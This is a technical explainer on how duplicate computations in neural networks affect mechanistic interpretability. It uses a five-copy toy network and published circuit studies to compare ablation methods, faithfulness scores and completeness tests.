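# Duplicate computations in neural networks: when an explanation may leave copies out

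## Networks with duplicate computations, and what an explanation of them names

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside trained neural networks produce the networks' outputs. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence with the right name, and looks for the parts of the network responsible for it. This is harder when a network computes the same thing several times. For example, five parts might each compute the same intermediate result, and a later step might average the five results or take a majority vote. An explanation that names only one of those parts can still give the network's output on every input. The main tests for explanations give different results in such cases, as Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) pointed out in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*.

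### Networks and explanations as graphs

A computational graph is a diagram of a calculation. Each node is one step, and arrows, called edges, run from each node to the nodes that use its result. Researchers choose how finely to divide a network into nodes. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, a node can be a single neuron, a whole layer, or an attention head, a unit that moves information from one position in the text to another.

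The graph also records what causes what. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, treat a language model as a causal model in which each node has a function that computes its value from the values of its parents. They intervene on a node by replacing its function with a constant, then recompute everything downstream using that constant. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, also intervene more narrowly on a single edge, so that one receiving node gets the altered value and all the others get the true one.

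An explanation is a second, smaller graph with a map from its nodes to the network's nodes. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, gives this idea a precise format. The map may not send two steps of the explanation to the same node, and every edge in the smaller graph must also exist between the corresponding nodes of the network. In one of the paper's examples, the explanation is that node A checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second number, and node D reports whether either check succeeded. The network also has a node C, which matches nothing in the explanation. Under the format's rules, leaving C out amounts to claiming that it does not matter to the behaviour.

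In the simplest explanations of this kind, the smaller graph is a piece of the network itself, called a circuit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, described a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Its 26 attention heads are mostly responsible for completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To run the circuit, they knocked out every attention head outside it and examined the network's output.

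### The five-copy network

Duplicates are easiest to study in a network small enough to check by hand. It takes an input $x$ and answers a yes/no question $g$ about it, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. The answer is yes for half of all inputs. Five nodes, $g_1$ to $g_5$, each compute $g$ in exactly the same way; these are the copies. A last node turns their five results into one output by a combining rule, which is either the average

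$$A(x) = \frac{g_1(x) + g_2(x) + g_3(x) + g_4(x) + g_5(x)}{5}$$

or a majority vote $V(x)$, which is 1 when at least three of the copies are 1 and 0 otherwise.

On any ordinary input the copies agree, so $A(x)$ and $V(x)$ both equal $g(x)$. Someone watching only inputs and outputs would have to intervene on the network to tell the two rules apart, or to discover that it holds five copies rather than one.

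The explanation "the network computes $g$ and outputs the result" has a graph with three nodes in a chain (input, $g$ and output). One map sends the middle node to $g_1$ and leaves $g_2$ to $g_5$ unmatched, which makes $g_1$ a named copy and the other four omitted copies. Another map sends the middle node to all five copies. Redwood Research's format doesn't allow this directly, but it lets the researcher first redraw the network's graph to group several computations into one node. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) allows it directly. It sorts the network's variables into clusters, one for each variable of the explanation, and puts any leftovers in a cluster of "forgotten" variables. With all five copies in one cluster, five ones translate to "yes" and five zeros to "no". A mixed setting such as 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 can be left untranslated, because the definition doesn't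 require a map to cover every setting.

These two explanations look the same without their maps, which show that one accounts for five copies and the other for only one. People who disagree about "the explanation" of a duplicated computation therefore need to state their maps first.

### How copies combine

Majority vote belongs to a family of rules that output 1 when at least $t$ of the five copies do. Setting $t = 1$ gives a logical OR, and $t = 5$ gives a logical AND. The rules differ in how many copies can be wrong without making the output wrong.

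| Rule | Copies needed for a yes | Wrong copies tolerated when the answer is yes | Wrong copies tolerated when the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| AND | 5 | 0 | 4 |

OR is therefore redundant in one direction only. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a node C that computes A OR B. Overwriting A with its value from an altered prompt, one that should lead to a different answer, does not change C, because B still has its original value. But if the network runs on the altered prompt and only A is restored to its original value, C recovers. For an AND, the results swap. A researcher who runs only the first experiment, one component at a time, will wrongly conclude that neither input to the OR matters.

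When the output is an average of the copies, every copy affects it, but none can move it by more than a fifth. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call a node that sums its inputs an ADDER gate, and they looked for AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small. After sorting edges by gate type, they removed one or two edges into the same node and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. At AND gates, removing one edge changed it about as much as removing both. At OR gates, removing one edge changed it little. At ADDER gates, removing two edges changed it much more than removing one.

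A backup, by contrast, acts only when another component fails. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that start carrying the right name to the output when the heads that normally do so are removed. Similarly, McGrath and colleagues found that overwriting one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model made a later one contribute more. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backups as OR gates, though backups restore only part of what the network lost, roughly 0.7 of it in McGrath and colleagues' work.

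A backup component is only partly like one of two copies joined by an OR. Those copies both output 1 on every yes input, so anyone who inspects an ordinary run will find them. A backup does little or nothing on an ordinary run, and strictly it is not a copy, because its value depends on the state of the primary component as well as on the input. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a search method that uses this dependence. It first disables a known set of components, then ranks the remaining ones by how much more their removal matters than it did before.

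### When an average becomes a vote

The average of five values, each 0 or 1, is above one half exactly when at least three of them are 1, so applying a cut-off at one half after the averaging step gives a majority vote.

A researcher can add that cut-off through the choice of measure, without changing the network. Suppose the answer is yes and someone overwrites the copies with 0, one at a time. The average falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and finally 0. A loss, which is a continuous measure of how wrong the output is, changes at every step. Squared error, for example, rises to 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 and finally 1. Accuracy, which counts only whether the rounded answer is right, stays perfect through the first two replacements and drops at the third. Measured by accuracy, only the third copy appears to matter, although all the copies are identical.

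Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an all-or-nothing measure, such as accuracy, can make a real contributor look irrelevant because it does not cross the threshold by itself, and can give all the credit to whichever contributor happens to push the result over. They recommend continuous measures for exploring a network, but find accuracy more defensible for confirming a finished hypothesis, since getting the answer right is in some sense the goal.

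Language models have the same structure on a larger scale. Many components add to the score of each possible next word, and the model picks the word with the highest score. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, overwrote every subset of 12 selected neurons while small models answered a riddle about *The Lion King*. The neurons' effects accumulated gradually, as in a sum, though the neurons need not be copies of one another. The preferred answer switched from "Scar" to "Simba" only when the total effect was large enough, and in Qwen3-1.7B the smallest subset that caused the switch had four neurons.

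*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) contains a theorem about the same effect. It considers two largely different sets of edges whose contributions to the answers' scores differ by at most $\delta$. If $\delta < \gamma/2$, where $\gamma$ is the margin by which the correct answer leads, then a circuit built from either set preserves accuracy exactly. This is because the leader's score can drop by at most $\delta$ and a rival's can rise by at most $\delta$, so the gap closes by at most $2\delta$. The theorem assumes that contributions add up and that the network is close to linear around the inputs in question, so it describes what can happen in a real transformer but not how often it does.

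### Three ways to ablate a copy

Ablating a node means replacing its activation (its value on the current input) with a value that carries no information about that input. Researchers mostly use one of three replacements, each illustrated below on a single copy, $g_5$, under the averaging rule.

Zero ablation sets $g_5$ to 0. If the answer is yes, the output drops from 1 to 0.8. If the answer is no, the output doesn't change, because $g_5$ was already 0. Zero isn't a neutral value in this network, because it stands for "no". Wang and colleagues object to zero ablation for a related reason: later nodes may rely on a component's usual activation as a fixed offset, and zeroing the component also removes that offset.

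Mean ablation sets $g_5$ to its average over all inputs, which is one half. The output becomes 0.9 when the answer is yes and 0.1 when it is no.

Resampling ablation gives $g_5$ the value it takes on another input, drawn at random. When the answer is yes, the output stays at 1 half the time and falls to 0.8 the other half. The average output is 0.9, the same as under mean ablation, but the squared error is 0 on half the draws and 0.04 on the rest, which averages to 0.02. Under mean ablation it is always 0.01. McGrath and colleagues note that mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many different activations.

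In a trained network, the choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion. Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B to pick capital cities from two options and zeroed 12 selected neurons, which cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27 percent. Replacing the same neurons' values with their mean, or with their values from other questions (resampling), changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activation on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model depended on, with no sign that it carried information about a particular city. Redwood Research distinguishes the claim that the information in a component's output does not matter from the claim that deleting the component would have no effect. It prefers resampling because resampling tests the first claim.

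### Two ways to leave a copy out

"Leaving out" $g_2$ to $g_5$ can mean running the explanation as a separate program that computes only the named copies and averages them. Because the copies are identical, the average is exactly $g(x)$, the same as the network's output, for any of the 31 non-empty sets of copies. The outputs can differ if the copies are not identical. If $g_3$ wrongly outputs 0 on some input where the other copies output 1, the network outputs 0.8, a program that computes only $g_1$ outputs 1, and a program that computes only $g_3$ outputs 0.

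It can also mean keeping the whole network and ablating the omitted copies, as circuit researchers usually do. The last node then still adds up five values and divides by five. When the explanation names only $g_1$, the two procedures give different results.

| What the researcher runs | Output when the answer is yes | Output when the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation as its own program | 1 | 0 |
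| The network, omitted copies set to zero | 0.2 | 0 |
| The network, omitted copies set to their mean | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The network, omitted copies resampled separately | 0.2 to 1, averaging 0.6 | 0 to 0.8, averaging 0.4 |

Li and Janson distinguish two ways ablation can harm a network. Deletion destroys information that later steps needed, while spoofing feeds those steps misleading information through the replacement value. In the five-copy network, deletion does no harm because $g_1$ still computes the answer. All the damage in the table comes from spoofing, because the four ablated copies still count toward the average. Li and Janson propose using the replacement constant that does the least harm. For squared error that constant is one half, which mean ablation already uses, so the output is still 0.6 when it should be 1. With an OR rule instead of an average, copies set to zero don't affect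 the result, so the ablated network again outputs $g(x)$.

Trained networks can also have more than one valid explanation, like the hand-built example with its 31 sets. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions and listed every valid explanation of them. They found several error-free circuits in a single network, and the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the network's size.

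An explanation that names $g_1$ and omits the other four copies therefore raises two questions. The first is which criteria it meets, which will depend on the combining rule, the measure and the kind of ablation. The second is whether meeting those criteria shows that nothing is missing. The explanation may pass a test because the other copies add nothing to understand, or because the test could not have detected them. Wang and colleagues raised the latter concern with an imagined model containing two identical circuits.

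## How many copies an explanation needs to reproduce the behaviour

Faithfulness is usually the first thing researchers check about a circuit. They ablate everything outside it and compare the result with the intact network's behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared the margin by which GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one. Writing $F(M)$ for the whole model's average margin and $F(C)$ for the average margin when only the circuit $C$ is left intact, they measured

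$$|F(M) - F(C)|,$$

where smaller is better. The whole model's margin was 3.56 and the difference was 0.46, so the circuit fell 13 percent short.

A difference between averages can hide errors that cancel. Suppose $F$ were simply the five-copy network's output under the averaging rule. Mean ablation would leave it at 0.5 however many copies the explanation omitted, because the output falls on yes inputs by as much as it rises on no inputs. It is safer to compare the outputs one input at a time:

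$$\text{error}(C) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[d(f(x), f_C(x))\big].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output, $f_C(x)$ is its output with the omitted copies ablated, and $d$ measures the difference between them. For the average, $d$ is the squared difference. For the vote, $d$ is 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree, so accuracy is one minus the error. The explanation names $k$ of the five copies and omits the other $m = 5 - k$. The figures below for the five-copy network come from working through the cases by hand, not from a published experiment.

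### When the copies vote

| Replacement for the omitted copies | 1 named | 2 named | 3 named | 4 named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their mean | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Zero | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Their values on one shared random input | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Their values on separate random inputs | 68.75% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

Under mean ablation, each omitted copy is set to one half, which favours neither answer. If the last node outputs yes when the average of the copies exceeds one half, a single named copy is enough to determine the output, because the average is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{10}$ on a yes input and $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{k}{10}$ on a no input. If the last node instead counted copies exactly equal to 1, each omitted copy would count as a no, and the mean-ablation row would match the one for zero ablation.

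The perfect score for one copy also depends on $g$ being true about half the time. If $g$ is true on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the omitted copies take the value $p$, which pulls the average towards the more common answer. One named copy can outweigh that pull only when $p$ is between 3/8 and 5/8, and two can when it is between 1/6 and 5/6. With $p = 0.2$, for example, one named copy raises the average to only 0.36 on a yes input, so the network answers no to every input and scores 80 percent, which it could do without computing $g$.

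Zero ablation makes every copy left out of the explanation vote "no". The network is still always right on "no" inputs, but on "yes" inputs it is right only if the explanation includes at least three copies.

When the omitted copies all take their values from one other input, they all favour the same answer. Three or four omitted copies outweigh the copies named in the explanation, so the network gives the other input's answer, which happens to be correct half the time. The accuracy is the same as under zero ablation, but the errors are split equally between yes and no inputs.

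When the unnamed copies receive separate inputs, they no longer have to vote the same way. With one named copy and a yes input, a yes majority requires at least two yes votes from the other four copies, each of which is a coin flip. This happens in 11 of the 16 possible outcomes. With two named copies, it requires at least one yes vote from the other three, which happens in 7 of 8 outcomes. By symmetry, the counts are the same for a no input. Tests differ in whether they draw shared or separate inputs, and in causal scrubbing the sampling rule determines which are used.

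An explanation that names three copies therefore passes every version of the test. If it names only one or two, its score depends on how the researcher fills in the rest.

### When the copies are averaged

Now take $n$ copies and omit $m$ of them. The intact output is $g(x)$. Replacing the omitted copies' values with $r_1, \dots, r_m$ changes the output by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(r_j - g(x)\big).$$

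Under mean ablation every $r_j$ equals the average of $g$, so the change is $m/n$ times the distance between $g(x)$ and its average. The expected squared error is

$$\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^2 \mathrm{Var}(g),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(g)$, the variance of $g$, is 1/4 when the answer is yes half the time. With one shared random input, the difference between two independent draws of $g$ replaces the distance from the average. Its mean square is $2\,\mathrm{Var}(g)$, which doubles the error.

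With separate inputs, squaring the sum gives $m$ squared terms, each averaging $2\,\mathrm{Var}(g)$, and $m(m-1)$ cross terms. Each cross term averages $\mathrm{Var}(g)$, because its two factors share the same $g(x)$. The total is

$$\frac{2m + m(m-1)}{n^2}\,\mathrm{Var}(g) = \frac{m(m+1)}{n^2}\,\mathrm{Var}(g).$$

For five copies the squared errors are:

| Copies named | Mean | One shared input | Separate inputs |
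|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation gives the same figures as one shared input, though only because $g$ is true half the time.

Omitting any copy causes some error. Li and Janson proved that no replacement chosen independently of the input, whether fixed or random, can cause less error than the best constant. Here that constant is the mean, so the first column shows the lowest error possible with such a replacement.

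But omitting one copy adds very little error when there are many. With 100 copies, omitting one adds an error of 0.000025 under mean ablation. Omitting 20 adds 0.01, the same as omitting one of five. A researcher who tolerates an error of 0.01 can leave out a fifth of the copies, however many there are.

### What the score depends on

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use a harsher replacement than a random input. They pair each input with a corrupted one that calls for a different answer, and give everything outside the circuit its values from the corrupted run. They then rescale the circuit's performance $s$ to

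$$\frac{s - b'}{b - b'},$$

where $b$ is the whole model's performance on the original input and $b'$ its performance on the corrupted one. A score of 1 means the circuit preserves the behaviour completely.

In the five-copy network, every omitted copy now pushes towards the wrong answer. Under the averaging rule, an explanation that names $k$ copies scores $k/5$. Under the vote, it scores 0 if it names one or two copies and 1 if it names three or more. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recover at least 85 percent of performance. By that standard, an explanation that names four copies would fail under averaging, at 80 percent, while one that names only three would pass under the vote with a perfect score.

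In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that go into any such score, including the replacement value and whether to ablate whole components or single connections. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored lower under resampling than under mean ablation, and the scores in the five-copy network differ in the same direction.

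Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it. In the voting network, for example, a single named copy only has to break a tie under mean ablation, but when the four omitted copies share a random input, they vote together and the named copy has to outvote them.

Whether a test keeps whole components or individual connections can matter just as much. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares a test that keeps only the connections a search selected with one that keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. The looser test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit can seem accurate because of connections it leaves out.

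Li and Janson's measurements suggest that replacement values cause much of the loss from ablation in trained networks too. They ablated components of GPT-2 small one at a time on the name-completion task. For the median component, the best constant caused 33 percent as much loss as mean ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 11 percent as much as zeroing. The best constant deletes just as much information as the other methods, so their extra loss comes from spoofing.

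### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Faithfulness alone doesn't require an explanation to leave anything out, because the whole network is always faithful to itself. Minimality is the criterion that favours small circuits. Wang and colleagues measured it by scoring each component's contribution to their circuit, while others report the fraction of the network's connections that the circuit includes.

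For the five-copy vote with one shared random input, the smallest faithful circuits contain three copies each, and there are $\binom{5}{3} = 10$ of them. With mean ablation, there are five, each containing a single copy. For the average, the only circuit with zero error contains all five copies. If an error of 0.01 is allowed, there are five smallest circuits, each omitting a different copy.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimality and illustrates them on a toy network. The network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six components that feed an XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Component $v_1$ computes $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ both compute $x_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ both compute $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, and $v_6$ is always 0. Two copies of the same value cancel out under XOR, so the network outputs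 $x_2$.

| Kind | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |
| Subset | Removing any group of one or more components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Local | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Quasi | Removing some particular component breaks it | $v_1, v_6$ |

Each kind implies those below it. Hadad and colleagues mistakenly give $v_1$ to $v_5$ as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. Removing any one of those five changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal. The pair $v_1, v_6$ is only quasi-minimal, because removing $v_1$ changes the output but removing $v_6$ does not.

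Duplicates can make the results of removing components one at a time misleading, as in the locally minimal example. Removing only $v_2$ leaves nothing to cancel $v_3$, which makes the output wrong, so both copies look essential. But removing both together doesn't change the output. Voting copies have the opposite effect, because removing any one of the five is harmless and so none looks essential.

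All ten three-copy circuits of the vote satisfy all four definitions, so the definitions cannot be used to choose among them. Quasi-minimality does not even rule out the whole network. If the node that counts the votes is a component, removing it breaks every circuit, so the whole network, with all five copies, is quasi-minimal.

### What a search can guarantee

A common way to find a small circuit is to go through the components in some order and drop each one whose removal leaves the circuit faithful. On the voting network, a search that starts at $g_1$ keeps $g_3$, $g_4$ and $g_5$, while one that starts at $g_5$ keeps $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$.

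Hadad and colleagues prove that one such pass ends in a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The vote satisfies this condition, but the XOR network doesn't, because $v_1$ alone is faithful and $v_1$ with $v_2$ is not. Without monotonicity, repeating the pass until it removes nothing more guarantees only local minimality. A binary search needs far fewer tests but guarantees only quasi-minimality.

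To find the smallest faithful circuit, one can look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If faithfulness is monotonic, the smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit. In the voting network, any three of the five copies form a blocking set, because removing them leaves only two, which is too few. The circuit therefore needs at least three copies, since a circuit with only two would miss the blocking set formed by the other three. In the averaging network, each copy is a blocking set by itself, so the circuit needs all five.

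The method takes a lot of computation when there are many copies. In their experiments, Hadad and colleagues checked blocking sets of at most three components. In a vote among seven copies, every blocking set of copies has at least four members, so the same search would find no evidence that any copy was needed.

They also replace spot checks of faithfulness with proofs. One guarantee covers every input in a continuous neighbourhood of the test inputs. The other, patching robustness, covers every set of values that the omitted components could take on a chosen range of inputs. Under this stricter test, a single copy of the voting network no longer gets the perfect score it got under mean ablation, because the omitted copies could all vote the other way, but three copies still pass. For the averaging network, $m$ omitted copies can shift the output by up to $m/5$, so the circuit passes only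 if the tolerance is at least that large.

On a small digit-recognition network with 31 neurons, only 56 percent of the circuits found with mean ablation passed the patching test. All the certified circuits passed, and they averaged 17 neurons, compared with 19 for the mean-ablation circuits. Certification took about 12 minutes per circuit, while the ordinary search took a fraction of a second. The largest network in the study had 72 components at the level examined, and current verification tools cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

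The proof that this kind of certified faithfulness is monotonic assumes that any values two groups of components can take separately, they can also take together. Exact copies violate this assumption because $g_1$ can be 1 and $g_2$ can be 0, but never on the same input. Faithfulness in the voting network is still monotonic, but this does not follow from the theorem.

### How many explanations pass in small trained networks

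In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ran the exhaustive search of small networks mentioned earlier to find out whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that learned to compute XOR.

They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they listed every possible circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that made no errors. For each circuit they kept, they then looked for every way to label its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations. Starting from the explanation, they took candidate formulas for XOR and looked for neurons whose values could represent each formula's intermediate steps, including when they swapped those values between inputs.

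The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in all. The second tested only two formulas and found 159 ways to place them in the network, with perfect placements for both. Duplicates can account for only part of this, because copies would explain why several circuits work but not why one fixed circuit has hundreds of labellings.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. The first search's counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

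Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a network with more to do would use its neurons more efficiently and so allow fewer alternatives. Lowering the training loss further made little difference to the number of circuits. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

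### Many circuits in language models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines whether this persists beyond toy networks, a question raised by Méloux and colleagues. The researchers extracted 75 circuits for copying a word from earlier in a sequence, using five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied how common the input words were and repeated each extraction three times. In the largest model, two circuits extracted from different samples of equally common words shared, on average, only 38 percent of their combined connections.

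These differences had little effect on what the circuits did. Connections found for only one frequency range were useless alone, but when added to the connections shared by every circuit type, they improved performance on the other ranges 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own range. The paper's interpretation is that the search finds one of a set of interchangeable circuits. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, a core shared by most input conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

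*All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes a more extreme case. Its search penalises any connection that an earlier circuit already used. On the name-completion task in GPT-2, it found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both scored 100 percent but shared only 96 connections. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one of twenty such runs, 11 appeared in all twenty.

The evidence doesn't show that these two circuits are copies of each other. Removing the first from the network leaves 1,193 of the second one's connections in place, but accuracy falls to 46 percent, about what guessing between the two names would give. Accuracy would have stayed high if the second circuit were a spare copy that could take over. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the rest of the network, when left on, interferes with the second circuit.

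The same paper also isolates three connections that together reach 86.7 percent accuracy with everything else set to zero. They are successive links in a single path from input to output, so they are not three copies of one computation. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8 percent or more, and removing any two lowers it to about 31 percent. A two-out-of-three vote would produce the same pattern. The paper does not explain why removing a second connection matters so much more than removing the first.

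Search order matters in trained models, as it does in the voting network. The paper reran ACDC, a widely used method that drops connections one at a time, and changed only the order in which it considered attention heads within a layer. When ACDC replaced the values carried by dropped connections with values from other inputs, the runs had 174 connections in common out of 608 found in total. When it replaced them with zeros, the runs had 302 in common out of 6,951.

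Some researchers try to get round this variation by keeping the components that many circuits share. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds a circuit for each input and keeps the components that appear in at least a chosen percentage of them. This works well for a component that every circuit needs, but it can fail for duplicates. If each circuit included three of the five voting copies at random, each copy would appear in about 60 percent of the circuits. A threshold of 50 percent would then keep all five copies, and a threshold of 70 percent would keep none, even though the network needs at least three to work.

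### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By that definition the ten circuits of the voting network are incompatible, even though they share the same algorithm, which computes $g$ three times and takes the majority. The description "any three of the five copies" would cover all ten, but a search that returns a single set of components cannot produce it.

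One argument against requiring a unique explanation is that if the goal is to predict or control what a network does, any explanation that achieves this may be good enough. In a dispute over interventions that may activate pathways the network does not normally use, one side objected that the resulting explanations misrepresent the mechanism, and the other replied that the explanations still allow prediction and control. Physics also has rival formulations that give identical predictions, such as Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, so requiring a single correct explanation may be too strict.

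The argument for a unique mechanistic explanation is that someone who asks how a network computes XOR wants to know which steps it takes, and thousands of incompatible answers don't provide that. This argument is stronger against rival algorithms than against interchangeable copies. Two different formulas for XOR give different intermediate steps, whereas choosing a different trio of voting copies changes only where in the network the same steps happen.

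Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest explanation still left more than one candidate in their networks. They also doubt that one extra component is a good enough reason to reject an explanation in favour of an entirely different one. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test, or in using causal abstraction, a stricter standard that requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give a causal justification for whatever it excludes.

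## Completeness tests for copies that were left out

When a few copies can produce the behaviour on their own, a faithfulness test does not show that an explanation has omitted the others. Wang and colleagues encountered this problem in GPT-2 small and proposed two further criteria, completeness and minimality. A circuit is complete if it contains everything the network uses for the behaviour, and minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant.

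### Two identical circuits joined by an OR

Wang and colleagues imagine a model $M$ with two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that share no components. Each circuit is a chain of steps that computes the answer, and an OR combines their results. An explanation that includes only $C_1$ is faithful, but Wang and colleagues still want it to include both circuits because the model uses both.

Their completeness test removes the same components from the circuit and from the whole network, then compares the two. For a circuit $C$ and a set $K$ of its components, the incompleteness score is

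$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

Here $F$ is average performance. Running $M \setminus K$ means ablating only $K$, while running $C \setminus K$ means also ablating everything outside the circuit. A complete circuit has a low score for every choice of $K$. When $K$ is empty, the score is the faithfulness measure from the previous section.

Suppose the answer in the example is "yes" half the time, $F$ is accuracy, and a circuit with any component missing outputs 0, meaning "no". Let the explanation be $C_1$ and let $K$ be all of $C_1$. Removing $K$ leaves nothing of the explanation, so it answers "no" on every input and is right half the time. The network without $K$ still has $C_2$ and is always right. The score is the difference between the two accuracies, 50 percentage points.

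Naming both circuits raises a different difficulty, because removing any one component then does no harm and every component looks unnecessary. The minimality test gets round this by allowing the researcher to remove other components first. For each component $v$ of the circuit, the researcher looks for a set $K$ of other components that makes

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

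large. If $v$ belongs to $C_1$, taking $K = C_2$ works. With $C_2$ gone, accuracy is 100 percent before $v$ is missing and 50 percent afterwards. The same argument covers the components of $C_2$, so the explanation that names both circuits is minimal.

This minimality standard is looser than Hadad and colleagues' local minimality, which the pair of circuits fails because it stays faithful when any one component is removed. The explanation that names only $C_1$ also meets the looser standard, with $K$ empty, but only the explanation that names both circuits is complete as well.

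### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues came to these criteria through an experiment on name-mover heads, the three attention heads that normally copy the right name to the output. Most types of head in their circuit had several members, so they checked whether they had missed any copies. When they knocked out all three name movers at once, the model's margin for the right name fell by only 5 percent. They then searched the altered network for heads that directly affected the output, found new ones, and added the eight most influential to the circuit as backup name movers.

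These eight heads were not exact copies of the originals. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two attended mainly to the wrong name. Part of the recovery came from heads that normally lower the score of the right name. They lowered it less after the knockout, and one began to raise it. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this. They thought training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and that redundancy was more likely to appear when researchers study a narrow part of a model's behavior.

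The finished circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. For $K$, Wang and colleagues instead used ten random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets that a greedy search built up one component at a time. The random sets and the classes all gave low incompleteness scores. The greedy search found scores as high as 3.09, compared with the intact model's margin of 3.56, so the circuit is incomplete by the paper's own criterion. One of the greedy sets combined two name movers with three heads from two other classes, and this mixture made it hard to work out what the circuit was missing.

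A smaller circuit with no backup heads had a margin within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the full circuit's margin differed by 0.46. Tests on random sets of heads and whole classes of heads easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, though the greedy search gave both circuits similarly high incompleteness scores. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness would have had no reason to prefer the circuit with the backups.

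Wang and colleagues had to remove the name movers before the backup heads counted as necessary in the minimality test, just as $C_2$ had to be removed before $C_1$ mattered. Even then, removing either of the two weakest backups lowered the margin only from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1 percent of the model's total margin. The score also measures only the size of a change, not its direction. With two name movers already gone, removing the third raised the circuit's margin from 1.91 to 2.11, and that rise counted as evidence that the head belonged in the circuit.

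### Three of five voting copies

The OR example is an easy case because removing any part of $C_1$ breaks the chain, so every non-empty $K$ exposes the missing circuit. Missing copies are harder to detect when the copies vote. Suppose the explanation of the five-copy network includes $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$, which are enough for perfect accuracy under every kind of ablation. The last node belongs to the explanation and stays in place. Removing $K$ leaves the explanation with $3 - |K|$ working copies and the network with $5 - |K|$.

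The accuracies from the previous section give the incompleteness scores below, in percentage points. With no working copies, accuracy is 50 percent.

| Replacement for ablated copies | $K$ = one named copy | $K$ = two | $K$ = all three | Sets $K$ that expose the omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their mean | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 of 8 |
| Zero | 50 | 50 | 0 | 6 of 8 |
| Values from one shared random input | 50 | 50 | 0 | 6 of 8 |
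| Values from separate random inputs | 12.5 | 31.25 | 37.5 | 7 of 8 |

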